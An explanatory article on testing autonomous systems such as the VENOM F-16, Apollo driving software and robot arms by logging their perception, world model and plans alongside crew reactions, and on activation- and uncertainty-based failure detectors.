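# Testing an autonomous system by recording its internal states and its crew's reactions

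## Why trials record both the machine and its crew

An autonomous system is a machine that perceives, reasons and selects actions in the physical world without continuous human control. Examples include driverless cars, uncrewed boats and fighter jets flown by software. Before anyone relies on such a machine, its developers and buyers run trials, which are planned runs under stated conditions to learn how it performs. In many trials, people are aboard or supervising, and evaluators can record them as well as the machine.

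In July 2026, a software agent took control of an F-16 in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet is one of six that the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, are modifying under the VENOM program. A switch in the cockpit moves the aircraft between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). The pilot handled the takeoff and stayed ready to take over at any time (Stars and Stripes, 2026). According to the US Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, pilots on these flights monitor the agent and make sure the flight meets its test objectives.

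A test engineer watches the data and judges the run but does not hold the controls. When the pilot flies alone, people on the ground do this work. On VENOM, this work began well before the first flight. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* quotes an Air Force officer who explains that engineers can run one combat scenario 1,000 times in simulation, study the variations in the agent's decisions and advise the developers. For live trials, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that testers have their own interface with real-time feedback on the system's behaviour.

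A flight like this can produce two records. One is telemetry, the measurements that equipment on the system takes and then stores or transmits. Telemetry traditionally covers speed, position and engine health, but with extra instruments it can also include internal states, such as the objects the software has detected, the plans it is comparing and the activity inside a neural network. The other record covers what the crew looked at, felt, said and did. The crew includes everyone who operates, supervises or rides in the system during the trial.

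Either record can contain warnings. In standard scoring, a warning about a real fault is a hit, a warning when nothing was wrong is a false alarm, and a real fault without a warning is a miss. Reducing false alarms usually increases misses, and vice versa. For example, a Doppler radar picks out moving targets by their speed, and wind can make the background look like a slow target. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms, but the radar then misses more real targets. Similarly, a car that brakes for every stationary radar echo will stop constantly and dangerously, but if it ignores them all, the driver has to notice a parked fire engine and brake.

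### Why outcomes are not enough

The radar and fire engine examples both come from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research corporation that works for the US government. Its researchers argue for recording machine and crew together. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) begins with the number of situations a tester would have to cover. An anti-lock brake responds when one easily understood sensor reading crosses a threshold, so ordinary testing is enough. A more capable system keeps a world model, which is a stored description of its surroundings and itself, and acts on a combination of its current inputs, memory, mission and available courses of action.

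The Department of Defense estimates that one autonomous system might meet billions to trillions of conditions and scenarios when weather, terrain, traffic, adversaries and friendly forces all vary together. Even thirty factors with only two settings each give 2^30 combinations, a little over a billion. At one run a minute, a test team would need about 2,000 years to run them all.

Sparrow and colleagues argue that when there are too many situations to test them all, testers of autonomous systems can't rely on a sample as pollsters do. A sample supports a conclusion about the whole only if the tester knows how often each situation will come up in service. For autonomous systems, nobody is likely to know that, even without an enemy trying to create difficult cases. The systems also respond in highly nonlinear ways to changes in their inputs, so good results at two test points guarantee little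 about the points in between.

Even where sampling is legitimate, clean runs justify less confidence than they seem to. If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n is roughly 3/p. A thousand clean runs of one VENOM scenario would therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, for that scenario and in that simulator. Military systems that contain explosives enter service after analyses put the probability of catastrophe below one in a million, or one in ten million. Showing one in a million through clean runs alone would take about three million runs, all drawn from the conditions of real use.

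Sparrow and colleagues conclude from this that mission results and "black box" tests, which cover only inputs and outputs, cannot establish that a system's decisions are dependable. Evaluators need to see into the decision process. When something goes wrong, they need to know whether the sensor, perception, reasoning or choice of action was at fault so they know what to repair.

When people share the work with a machine, a trial needs to record them too. Suppose a radar display cues its operator to threats, and the operator keeps missing one type. The radar may never have detected it, or the software may have misclassified it, determined that it needed no cue, or cued it poorly. The cue may also have appeared without the operator noticing it. The mission result is the same in all five cases. A log of the machine can distinguish the first four, but identifying the fifth also requires evidence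 about the operator.

Instead of exhaustive testing, the IDA researchers propose an assurance argument, a reasoned case for dependability that uses all the available information as evidence. They acknowledge that the tools for it were missing in 2018, and they list how to instrument both human and machine decisions among the open problems.

### What a view of the reasoning adds

A system can do the right thing for a bad reason. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose vision component triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, regardless of shape. The vehicle might score perfectly on a course with ordinary stop signs. Testers who could see which features triggered the stop would know to hang an awning of that red beside the road, and the vehicle would stop for it by mistake.

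This is a strong reason to record internal states, but a much weaker reason to trust a system whose internal states look fine. Even if logs show sound reasoning in fifty runs, an evaluator needs grounds for thinking that the same reasoning will operate in the fifty-first. Those grounds can be thin when the component learned its behaviour from examples. Sparrow and colleagues concede that researchers have no theory for assessing the quality of decision-making in general, as opposed to decision-making in a specific scenario. The Department of Defense adds that logs may not make an AI component understandable at all, and that test results for a system which keeps learning in service describe it only as it was when tested.

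Testers who can see inside the system still face the sampling problem, but they learn more from each run. If they see why a run succeeded, they can pick the next run to challenge that reason, which is better than drawing another at random from a trillion. The IDA researchers want this visibility both to guide the search for problem areas and to judge the system's decisions.

### Safeguard, teammate and witness

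The crew's record is harder to interpret than the machine's, because the same people may be doing three jobs at once.

The crew are a safeguard against accidents. A VENOM pilot can start and stop the autonomy in real time. When an AI agent controlled a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic in May and June 2025, a safety pilot was aboard to take back control, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. This safeguard also needs testing. In a case study that the Department of Defense summarises, experts ran a structured hazard analysis on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandated safety processes and before flight. They found that some procedures for handing control between human and machine were ambiguous, and that the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the human might be unsafe. In all, they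 found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

The crew may also be part of the team under test. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, describes the VENOM flights as "human-on-the-loop" testing, in which the software acts while a person supervises and can step in. The Department of Defense advises testers of such systems to assess whether the machine detects anomalies and alerts the human, and whether the human responds effectively. But a safety pilot is often a poor stand-in for the eventual operator. DARPA hopes this work will lead to pilots who command teams of uncrewed aircraft, which is a different job from sitting in one jet and watching one agent. Testers may therefore learn little about the future operator's workload by measuring the safety pilot's.

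Some systems are designed to work without a human teammate, but human limits can still affect their tests. Sparrow and colleagues note that the driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was there as an external safety monitor for a vehicle intended to drive itself. People are bad at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do, and the researchers argue that test planners have to design for this even when the product will have no driver.

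The crew's reactions can expose a fault that nobody thought to log. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a simulated trial with supervisors in place of crew, in which human assessors graded AI agents under a framework for assessing trainee controllers. After the assessors gave feedback on a rules-based agent named Hawk, the developers changed its internal logic so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. However, a favourable reaction may mean only that the machine did what the observer would have done. Hawk scored better for its controlling partly because its designers had built in solutions from human experts, and the assessors recognised the technique.

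These jobs get in each other's way. A pilot with orders to intervene early protects the aircraft, but the run then ends before anyone learns what the software would have done. Take the pilot's takeover as a warning that the machine is about to fail, and score it:

| | The machine would have failed | The machine would have coped |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot takes over | Hit, but nobody sees the failure | False alarm, but nobody sees the recovery |
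| Pilot leaves it alone | Miss, visible in the outcome | Correct silence, visible in the outcome |

When a pilot takes over, evaluators can't tell from outside whether the takeover was needed (a hit) or not (a false alarm), because they only see how the system would have done when the pilot doesn't intervene. Pilots who intervene early miss fewer failures but produce more runs that evaluators can't score. Ordering pilots to wait until the last moment reduces the number of these runs, but it leads to more misses and puts the crew at risk.

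The machine's record is useful when a pilot takes over before the software can carry out its plan. If the log contains that plan, evaluators can check it against the real positions of other aircraft, or run it forward in a simulator and accept the simulator's errors. They still can't observe how the plan would have turned out, but they can estimate it better than by guessing.

Automatic safeguards hide behaviour in the same way. The X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force converted for research, can disengage its test software when it detects unsafe commands, according to Calspan, a contractor on the aircraft. The Department of Defense favours such monitors, which it calls runtime assurance, partly because they let testers explore more aggressive behaviour without a catastrophe. The monitor adds evidence because some of those runs would never take place without it. However, once it intervenes,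 the rest of the run reflects the monitor's actions as well as those of the software under test.

A flight without a takeover can be just as ambiguous. The U.S. Air Force's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that neither the Secretary nor the safety pilot touched the controls during a flight in the X-62A. From that fact alone, a reader can't tell whether the safety pilot found nothing wrong, noticed a flaw and let it run, or had stopped paying close attention. Evaluators would need a record of the pilot's attention and remarks to know which.

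### Current practice

In its 2025 guidebook for test teams, which is advisory, the US Department of Defense treats recording the machine and recording its crew as separate methods. It lists cognitive instrumentation, meaning tools that record a system's perception, reasoning and planning, under test execution, as an "emerging solution" for which resources are lacking. It lists measures of the human-machine team under test planning. These cover clarity of roles, communication, and situation awareness, which is a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of it, and expectation of what comes next.

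Overall, the department considers the team measures "not yet comprehensive or mature" for several reasons. Current metrics rely on single-use test cases that don't account for people and machines working as partners. Reaction time and accuracy may not capture how a person performs in a complex setting, and questionnaires about the user's impressions are not enough by themselves. The methods also assume that people respond predictably, which may not be true under stress.

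The Department of Defense wants the testers' interface to capture data from cognitive instrumentation, and expects it to also help testers collect data on human-machine interactions and operator workload. A test team that followed this advice could have records of both the machine and its crew in one place, but it would still need a way to weigh them when the pilot's alarm conflicts with the machine's log.

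Engineers of uncrewed spacecraft have a similar need. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a "trust gap" in which autonomous spacecraft have had too little testing for operators to trust them, so operators don't allow much more. They propose a sequence of increasingly realistic trials, from simulation to orbit, along with software that monitors the controller in flight and software that overrides it near a safety limit.

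The sequence was tried on a small satellite whose neural network chose where it should point. Thousands of simple simulations came first, then ten tests on the flight processor and eight with flight hardware. In orbit, the controller had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a commanded direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. At about 1,250 seconds it stopped meeting the pointing requirement because the Sun had moved close to the commanded direction, and the controller correctly turned the sensor away to protect it. Judging by outcome alone would count this as a failure, just as it would count the stop-sign car's run as a success despite the bad reason behind it. A monitor that read the network's internal activity had predicted the decline in pointing from about 900 seconds.

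The framework of Hobbs and colleagues also calls for early trials with human operators on the ground, to measure situation awareness and workload and to work out how authority passes between human and machine. The satellite results they report cover only the machine: pointing error, angle to the Sun, rotation rates and the monitor's predictions.

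## Recording what the system perceives, infers and chooses

*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) compares cognitive instrumentation of software to measuring temperature, pressure or torque inside a machine. This instrumentation is easiest when the software consists of separate modules, because each module passes its result to the next as a message that a recorder can copy. In many driving systems, one module finds objects, another predicts how they will move, another plans a path, and another turns the plan into steering and braking. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these modular systems with end-to-end systems, which consist entirely of machine learning models and give engineers much less to inspect.

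The system itself has to record what it perceives, infers and chooses. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) explains that human notes are too coarse. Two situations that an observer would both describe as "car ahead, light rain" can differ in many input values. The software may then respond differently to each and seem random, even if it always responds the same way to identical inputs. Porter and colleagues treat the inputs and the resulting behaviour as the minimum to record. To find where an error began, testers also need the intermediate results, which no observer can see.

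### From sensor reading to command

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. A car comes up behind an almost stationary vehicle and stays there, although it has enough room to pass. On a road, the software would reach that decision in seven stages, each of which produces something to record.

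| Stage | In the overtaking example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Camera images and laser returns from the vehicle ahead | The readings, the sensor's calibration and the time of measurement |
| Detected object | A vehicle, with a position, size and speed | The label, the confidence in it, and any detections the software discarded |
| World model | A nearly stationary vehicle in this lane, with free space beside it | Each object's identity number and history, the map, and the car's own position |
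| Prediction | The vehicle may move and obstruct the overtake | Every predicted path, its probability and the period it covers |
| Candidate plans | Pass, or stay behind | All the plans, their scores and the reasons for rejecting any |
| Chosen plan | Stay behind | The plan, the rule that selected it and the current driving mode |
| Command | Hold a low speed | The steering, throttle and brake requests, and how the car responded |

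Each message needs timestamps for when the sensor took the measurement, when the module received its input and when the module finished processing it. A car at 20 metres per second covers two metres in a tenth of a second. If the log dates an object's position a tenth of a second late, evaluators may find a two-metre error that the perception module never made. Separate times for each stage also let evaluators see which module caused a slow response.

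The log must also record the software version. Zheng and colleagues created some of their test cases by replacing one function in the latest version of Apollo with its counterpart from an earlier version. They kept a case only if the latest version passed the scenario and the altered one failed. An engineer who didn't know which version had produced a log could search code that never contained the fault. Trained networks, settings and maps need version numbers for the same reason.

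The driving mode matters because Apollo runs different tasks when it follows a lane and when it crosses an intersection. HINT, a diagnostic tool built by Zheng and colleagues, identifies which tasks were relevant during a failure. With this step, HINT ranked the faulty class, a unit of code, among its top five candidates for seven of nine real bugs, compared with two without it.

### Finding the stage at fault

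Evaluators can compare each stage's output with what was true, and with what the stage should have produced from its inputs. They need both comparisons because an error in one stage can make the output of later stages wrong too. In the overtaking example, the vehicle ahead really was almost stationary, but the prediction module predicted that it would get in the way. The planner then stayed behind it, which was wrong in the actual situation but reasonable given the prediction. An evaluator who checked only whether each output fit the actual situation would blame the planner as well as the prediction module.

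HINT automates this reasoning. It puts the messages from all the modules on one timeline and calculates when the car was violating a requirement, such as completing its task. It then reconstructs a top-down view of the scene, and language models propose suspect modules and check them against the record. A module's output should follow from its inputs, fit what later modules did, and make sense given the map and nearby obstacles. If it doesn't, the tool classifies the anomaly as the source of the failure, an effect of an earlier error, an attempt to compensate for one, or incidental.

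HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real Apollo bugs. It made few mistakes on these bugs and on faults the researchers had planted, mostly confusing modules with closely related functions. When Zheng and colleagues removed the scene reconstruction and left only the numerical traces and the results of the requirement checks, HINT identified the right module for three of the nine bugs, and half of its attempts ran out of time. Even an accurate log may be of little use without a reconstruction of the traffic scene.

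Knowing which module is at fault is only a starting point for repair. Apollo's prediction module has more than 29,000 lines of code. The bug was in a filter meant to discard predicted lane changes by vehicles close to the car, to keep the car from being too cautious. The filter checked the distance but not whether the predicted path involved a lane change. It therefore discarded valid paths too, and the software picked a wrong one from those that remained.

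The first error gets harder to find as a run goes on. Shaw and colleagues point out that a driving system may call each module hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and that each action changes what the sensors detect next. One early mistake can make everything after it differ from a good run. ROCAS, a 2024 tool they summarise, reruns an accident with altered conditions and looks for the first module output that differs from a reference run. Porter and colleagues suggest working backwards through the stages and varying parts of the recorded data to find where the error arises. Another method, from 2016, saves the software's exact internal state so developers can reload the moment of failure.

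Replay works well for testing one module or one moment. But if an engineer changes a command, the car would move differently, and the images recorded after that point would no longer match what its cameras would capture. The engineer needs a simulator to test what happens next.

Finding out what was true can be just as difficult. A simulator holds the exact position of every object. On a test range, engineers can fit other vehicles with positioning equipment, but on a public road they may have only video that someone labels afterwards. Some comparisons also involve judgement, such as how much collateral damage is acceptable, and Porter and colleagues urge extreme caution before anyone scores a system against such a judgement as though it were the truth.

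### What kind of error it was

Evaluators who know where an error began still have to decide what to repair. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish several kinds of error that can look the same from outside.

To tell flawed perception from poor reasoning, evaluators need the sensor data that went into perception and the changes that followed in the world model. Perception turns voltages or photon counts into a statement, for example that a dog is 12 metres away on a certain bearing. Reasoning draws conclusions from that statement, such as where the dog will be in two seconds. Perception is at fault if there is no dog, and reasoning is at fault if there is a dog but the software had no good grounds for its forecast.

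Poor reasoning also differs from a bad choice. Sparrow and colleagues call a choice bad when it conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the system's understanding of the world is complete and correct. If the log contains only the winning plan and not the rejected ones, evaluators can't tell whether the software failed to generate a better plan or generated one and ranked it too low.

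A world model can be incorrect, meaning it contradicts reality, or incomplete, meaning it lacks something needed for good decisions. For example, a vehicle that uses feedback about the grip of its driven wheels to decide how to brake might brake much better on ice if it also had the temperature, the recent weather or a record of road surfaces. Detail matters too, since knowing that it has been raining for half an hour is more useful than knowing that it rained at some point this week.

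Comparing an incomplete model with reality won't reveal what is missing, because every entry in the model may be true. Engineers have to add the missing information and see whether the decisions improve. It helps to do this early, since the remedy may be a new sensor. More detail doesn't always help. Haugh and colleagues say the model needs the right kind of information, with enough resolution and accuracy for the mission.

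A bad algorithm and bad training data can also produce the same wrong output. If every training picture labelled as a cat contains a house cat or a tiger, the trained system will probably be poor at recognising cougars, even if its design and code are correct. Engineers can't tell which cause is at work from a log of the incorrect labels, so they have to retrain with other algorithms and other samples. Even this is unreliable for rare events, because developers often reuse the few examples they have, which makes all the test sets look alike.

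These distinctions depend on the software's design. Sparrow and colleagues accept that some AI methods, and people in many circumstances, do not cleanly separate perception, reasoning and selection.

### The radar operator's missed threat

Five failures could explain why the IDA's radar operator keeps missing one type of threat, from the radar never detecting it to the operator not noticing a cue, and a log can narrow them down.

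Suppose that 100 such threats appear over a series of trials. According to the log, the radar detected 96, and the software classified 90 correctly, decided that 88 needed a cue and displayed 85 cues as designed. The operator responded to 40. Of the 60 missed threats, the system failed to display 15 cues as designed, and the operator did not respond to the other 45. If the software had instead classified only 40 correctly and the operator had responded to all of them, the mission result would have been the same, but the classifier would have needed fixing.

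The operator may have left the 45 cues unanswered because the cue was faint or the training inadequate, rather than through carelessness. Sparrow and colleagues list underlying causes to consider once the failing stage is known, including poor interface design, poor operator training, coding errors, the wrong algorithm and unsuitable training data. Several of these causes may apply at once.

The radar's four misses also need explaining, because some are easier to fix than others. A Doppler radar should easily separate a fast-moving target from its background, so missing one suggests a fault that engineers can fix without making anything else worse. With a slow target, they have to trade misses against false alarms. A stationary target may look just like the objects around it, and perhaps no design of acceptable size, weight and power can detect it. Testers therefore need to log the speed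 and background of each missed target.

Some failures cannot be attributed to either the machine or the person. Sparrow and colleagues describe a team in which the machine pursues one workable plan while the human pursues another. Each decision may look sound when evaluators examine it separately.

### Warning signs in the log

Successful runs deserve the same scrutiny as failures because a system can succeed for a bad reason. The Department of Defense warns that delay, noise or poor calibration in one part of the decision process can grow into a serious problem in the rest. Evaluators can look for signs of instability before it affects the outcome, although each sign can also have a harmless cause.

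| Warning sign | How it appears in the log | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that keep changing | One object switches between "bicycle" and "vehicle" | A distant object is coming into clearer view |
| Lost tracks | An identity number disappears and a new one starts nearby | The object passed behind a lorry |
| Repeatedly revised predictions | The forecast position for one moment jumps at each update | The other driver changed course |
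| Alternating plans | The chosen plan switches back and forth within seconds | Two plans are almost equally good |
| Late responses | The time from measurement to command exceeds its limit | The vehicle was parked and the task had low priority |
| Disagreement between sensors | Radar and camera place one object in different positions | The object is at the edge of one sensor's range |

Changing labels and lost tracks are worrying partly because they affect prediction. If the software treats a relabelled object as new, it may discard the object's past movement and have little basis for predicting where it will go. The log of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 contains repeated label changes of this kind.

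Health flags show component faults, such as a camera that has stopped sending images, a crashed program or an overheated processor. The Apollo car could fail to overtake even with every component running. Zheng and colleagues report that faults in driving software rarely cause explicit crashes, and the Department of Defense warns that integrated systems can fail despite "fully functioning" components. A log with no health flags is therefore weak evidence that the system's decisions were good.

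Software can be stable and still make bad decisions, because its predictions can be consistently wrong. For example, it may predict at every update that a parked car is about to pull out, even though the car never moves. Evaluators can find this error by comparing each prediction with the car's logged position a few seconds later. They need no outside measurement, provided that perception tracked the car correctly.

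When real faults are rare, most warnings may be false. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with a system that checks routes for mines. It raises an alarm on 99 of 100 mined routes and clears 95 of 100 safe ones. If one route in ten is mined, 69 per cent of its alarms are genuine, but the figure falls to 17 per cent if one in a hundred is mined. Similarly, if one stretch of driving in a hundred contained a real fault, about five in six warnings from an equally accurate alarm for label changes would be false. The warnings could still help evaluators decide which stretches to examine first, but each would be poor evidence that a particular stretch contained a fault.

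### Difficulties with recording

A world model may contain little that a person would recognise. Sparrow and colleagues describe it as a database with built-in assumptions, and note that the information most useful to a machine may differ from what a human would want for the same mission. According to Haugh and colleagues, a complete description of the system's state is usually too complex to understand, while a small selection usually explains too little. Engineers have to find the smallest sufficient set of measurements and build an explanation from it. An explanation that helps a developer repair the system may be far too unwieldy for an operator deciding whether to trust it.

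One response is to have the system report its own reasons. Haugh and colleagues consider this promising, but engineers would still need internal measurements to check that the reports were true. Porter and colleagues prefer to design modules that exchange readable results, such as an object's label and position, so that engineers can record what passes between them. This helps less with a neural network inside a single module, where it may be unclear which activations matter.

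The amount of data is also a problem. An uncompressed high-definition colour camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour. A list of 100 tracked objects, at 200 bytes each and ten updates a second, produces less than one gigabyte an hour. Porter and colleagues suggest that testers may have to record everything at first and can cut this to a core set once they know which variables matter. They also want engineers to be able to record other variables after an update or an accident.

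Another way to save space is to keep the object lists throughout and save camera images only around a warning. But if the perception system fails to detect a pedestrian and nobody notices, nothing triggers the recorder to save the images that would reveal the mistake. Testers could reduce this risk by also saving images from randomly chosen periods.

Analysts also need help with the volume of recordings. ACAV, another 2024 tool that Shaw and colleagues describe, cuts long accident recordings down to the periods that matter for safety. Zheng and colleagues found that ACAV remained partly competitive with HINT on collisions but did not cover broken traffic rules or unfinished tasks well.

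The Department of Defense expects cognitive instrumentation to add significant engineering and software costs. Porter and colleagues reply that the same recordings can support training, monitoring in service and later improvements, and they want buyers to require the equipment from the start. Buyers also need legal rights to the data, because manufacturers' proprietary claims have already kept testers from seeing inside some otherwise transparent systems. The recordings also need protection, because an adversary with access might read them to partly reverse-engineer the system or alter them to corrupt its future training or evaluation.

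Recording can also change the behaviour under test. In its advice on runtime monitors, the Department of Defense notes that observing a running program usually slows it somewhat, but gives no measured figures. Suppose a planner has 100 milliseconds to produce a plan and normally takes 95. If recording adds 10 milliseconds, the planner will miss a deadline it would otherwise have met. The extra delay could also hide a fault that occurs only when two messages arrive close together.

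Engineers can measure how recording affects the system's timing by running the same scenarios with recording on and off. They can also leave the recorder in place when the system enters service, so that the tested and fielded versions run the same way. On small vehicles, limits on space, weight and power may rule that out.

### Tools in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook has no dedicated resources on cognitive instrumentation to recommend, so it refers test teams to a 2019 paper on explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. There is also little research on diagnosing driving systems. Shaw and colleagues found only 15 papers on debugging them, and two of those analyse past bugs and repairs without proposing a method.

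HINT, which Zheng and colleagues published in July 2026, narrows part of this gap. It turns a recorded failure into a ranked list of suspect code without rerunning the simulation. It correctly diagnosed eight of nine real bugs, but that is a small sample. If the bugs were a random selection, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 52 to 99.7 per cent.

The tests also took place in a simulator, where the true positions of other vehicles were available. They covered faults in prediction, planning and control but not perception, and every failure followed within five seconds of the faulty behaviour. HINT requires someone to have identified a failure already. It isn't designed to detect when a run succeeded for a bad reason, as when a car stops correctly only because it stops at any patch of the right shade of red.

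Test teams can already borrow the method's use of planted faults. Zheng and colleagues planted 63 faults in Apollo, including reversed conditions, missing safety checks and wrong thresholds, and measured how well HINT traced them. The test interface that the Department of Defense recommends would similarly let testers inject software faults and alter sensor readings. Before a trial, a team could plant a few faults and ask evaluators who don't know what they are to find them from the log. If the evaluators can't, the team needs to change the log's contents before the trial begins.

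## Warning signals inside learned control systems

Engineers could trace the overtaking bug in Apollo because its modules pass readable messages to one another. Many newer robots and some experimental cars produce no such messages because they run on a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes in camera images, the machine's position and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs movements.

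The network's internal state consists only of activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the layer before. Training adjusts the network until its movements resemble those in human demonstrations. It doesn't assign a cup, a pedestrian or a plan to any single number, so information about a cup is usually spread across thousands of numbers that also carry other information. A recorder can copy them all, but an evaluator examining the copy would find no list of objects and no rejected plans.

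Evaluators can look for statistical signs of trouble by comparing the network's activations with those from earlier successes and failures. They can also run the network several times on the same camera image and measure how much the proposed actions vary, or make small random changes to its weights, the values it learned in training, and measure how much the actions change. None of these measurements describes the scene, so researchers have to show by experiment that they rise before or during failures.

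### Detecting failure from activations

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a failure detector for robot arms that uses the control model's activations. Vision-language-action models succeed on 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they trained on, but on only 30 to 60 per cent at new ones. A useful detector therefore has to work on new tasks, for which nobody has collected any failures.

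Each time the model chooses its next movements, SAFE copies the activations from the final layer before the model converts them into actions. This layer produces several sets of activations at once, for example one for each piece of the output. The researchers reduced these to a single list of numbers by averaging them or keeping only the first or last set, and chose the method that worked best on familiar tasks.

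To train the detector, the researchers ran the robot on several tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure. They didn't have to mark when a failed run went wrong. A small network, *g*, then learned to convert the activations at each moment, *e*, into a single number. In the simpler of two versions, the failure score at time *t* is the running total:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

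The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the total throughout failed runs and lowers it throughout successful ones. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier moments, and gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a total. Either version adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

In one simulated run, the robot started normally, and its activations resembled those from successful runs. Then it dropped a pot, and the activations moved into a region that also contained failures from other tasks. In other runs, the robot missed an object but still made the placing motion, and the score crossed the alarm threshold. On a real arm, the alarm came after the arm froze or an object slipped from its gripper. In successful runs, the score stopped rising once the task was complete.

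Gu and colleagues measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On unseen tasks in simulation, the simpler version averaged 0.78 and the LSTM 0.77. The best alternative, which compared activations with stored examples, reached 0.74. Methods that used the probabilities the model assigned to its own outputs reached 0.62 at most.

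Failures were harder to detect on the real robot. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. No method scored above 0.64 on the three tasks they kept out of training. They suspect that the real tasks were more varied, so the failures had less in common. In one of the simulated tests, most failures were alike, with the movements becoming unstable and the arm swinging out of the camera's view. A detector trained on such runs may recognise one model's typical failure rather than failure in general.

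Differences in run length could also have biased the experiment, as they could in any trial. The simulator stopped a run as soon as the robot succeeded, so failed runs always lasted longest, and a detector that only counted time would have scored perfectly. The researchers therefore compared runs of each task only up to the length of the shortest run. Road trials could have the opposite bias, because safety drivers cut bad runs short.

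### Alarms from uncertain actions

SAFE needs failed runs to learn from, and crashing an aircraft thirty times per manoeuvre to collect them isn't feasible. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a failure predictor that uses only successful runs. It works with generative policies, which produce actions by refining random noise, so different noise can lead to different actions in the same situation.

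FIPER combines two warning signals. The first compares the outputs of a fixed random network with those of a second network trained to copy them on observations from successful runs. A large difference suggests that an observation is unfamiliar. The second signal is the entropy of a batch of sampled actions, which is low when the actions fall into a few tight clusters and high when they scatter. Variance would be misleading when, for example, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, because its sampled actions may form two tight clusters far apart, giving a large variance even though both choices are good.

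FIPER sounds an alarm only when both signals have been high over a recent period, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair with real robots. They changed the sizes, shapes or starting positions of objects to provoke failures. FIPER caught about 91 per cent of the failures but also flagged 35 per cent of the successes. When either signal alone could trigger the alarm, it caught nearly every failure but flagged 95 per cent of the successes.

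Sampling shows how much one network's actions vary, but a network can produce the same wrong action every time. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore vary the network itself. They keep the noise fixed, make four copies of the network with slightly different weights, and measure how far the copies' proposed actions differ from one another and from those of the original, which alone controls the robot. If the training data established what to do in a situation, slightly different versions of the network should agree.

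In one simulated failure, the researchers moved a plate, and the robot put a bowl where the plate used to be. The disagreement score crossed its threshold before the mistake. Across 6,000 simulated runs with altered positions, scenery or objects, the method averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for sampling actions from the unaltered network.

Lee and Har's method needs tuning, although they call it training-free. On a real arm, a perturbation strength of 0.1 gave a ROC-AUC of 0.75 in preliminary runs, while a strength of 0.3 gave 0.40, which is worse than guessing. They used ten failed runs to choose the setting. They then tested the arm on a black cup after training it on a green one. A detector of unfamiliar observations scored 0.95, compared with 0.86 for their method. Unfamiliarity may have predicted failure well because the test involved only one task and one change.

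### Locating the start of a failure

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to activations and changes how the detector learns. SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did nothing wrong until the last few seconds. Park and colleagues require only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one. They also train the detector to give higher scores after the sharpest jump in a failed run than before it. The detector can then learn roughly when failures begin without labels for those moments.

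They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. On unseen simulated tasks, their detector scored between 0.71 and 0.89, depending on the model and benchmark, and the simpler version of SAFE scored between 0.64 and 0.80. On unseen tasks with a real robot arm, their detector scored 0.91 on cube tasks and 0.97 on kitchen tasks, while SAFE scored 0.80 and 0.88.

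| Method | Signal | Runs needed beforehand | Result in simulation | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, by Gu and colleagues | Activations | Successes and failures | ROC-AUC 0.78 on unseen tasks | ROC-AUC at most 0.64 on three unseen tasks |
| FIPER, by Römer and colleagues | Unfamiliar observations together with scattered actions | Successes | Balanced accuracy 0.66 to 0.73 on three tasks | Balanced accuracy 0.85 and 0.96 on two tasks |
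| Weight perturbation, by Lee and Har | Disagreement between altered copies | Successes, plus some failures for tuning | ROC-AUC 0.87, balanced accuracy 0.76 under changed conditions | ROC-AUC 0.86, balanced accuracy 0.83 with an unfamiliar cup |
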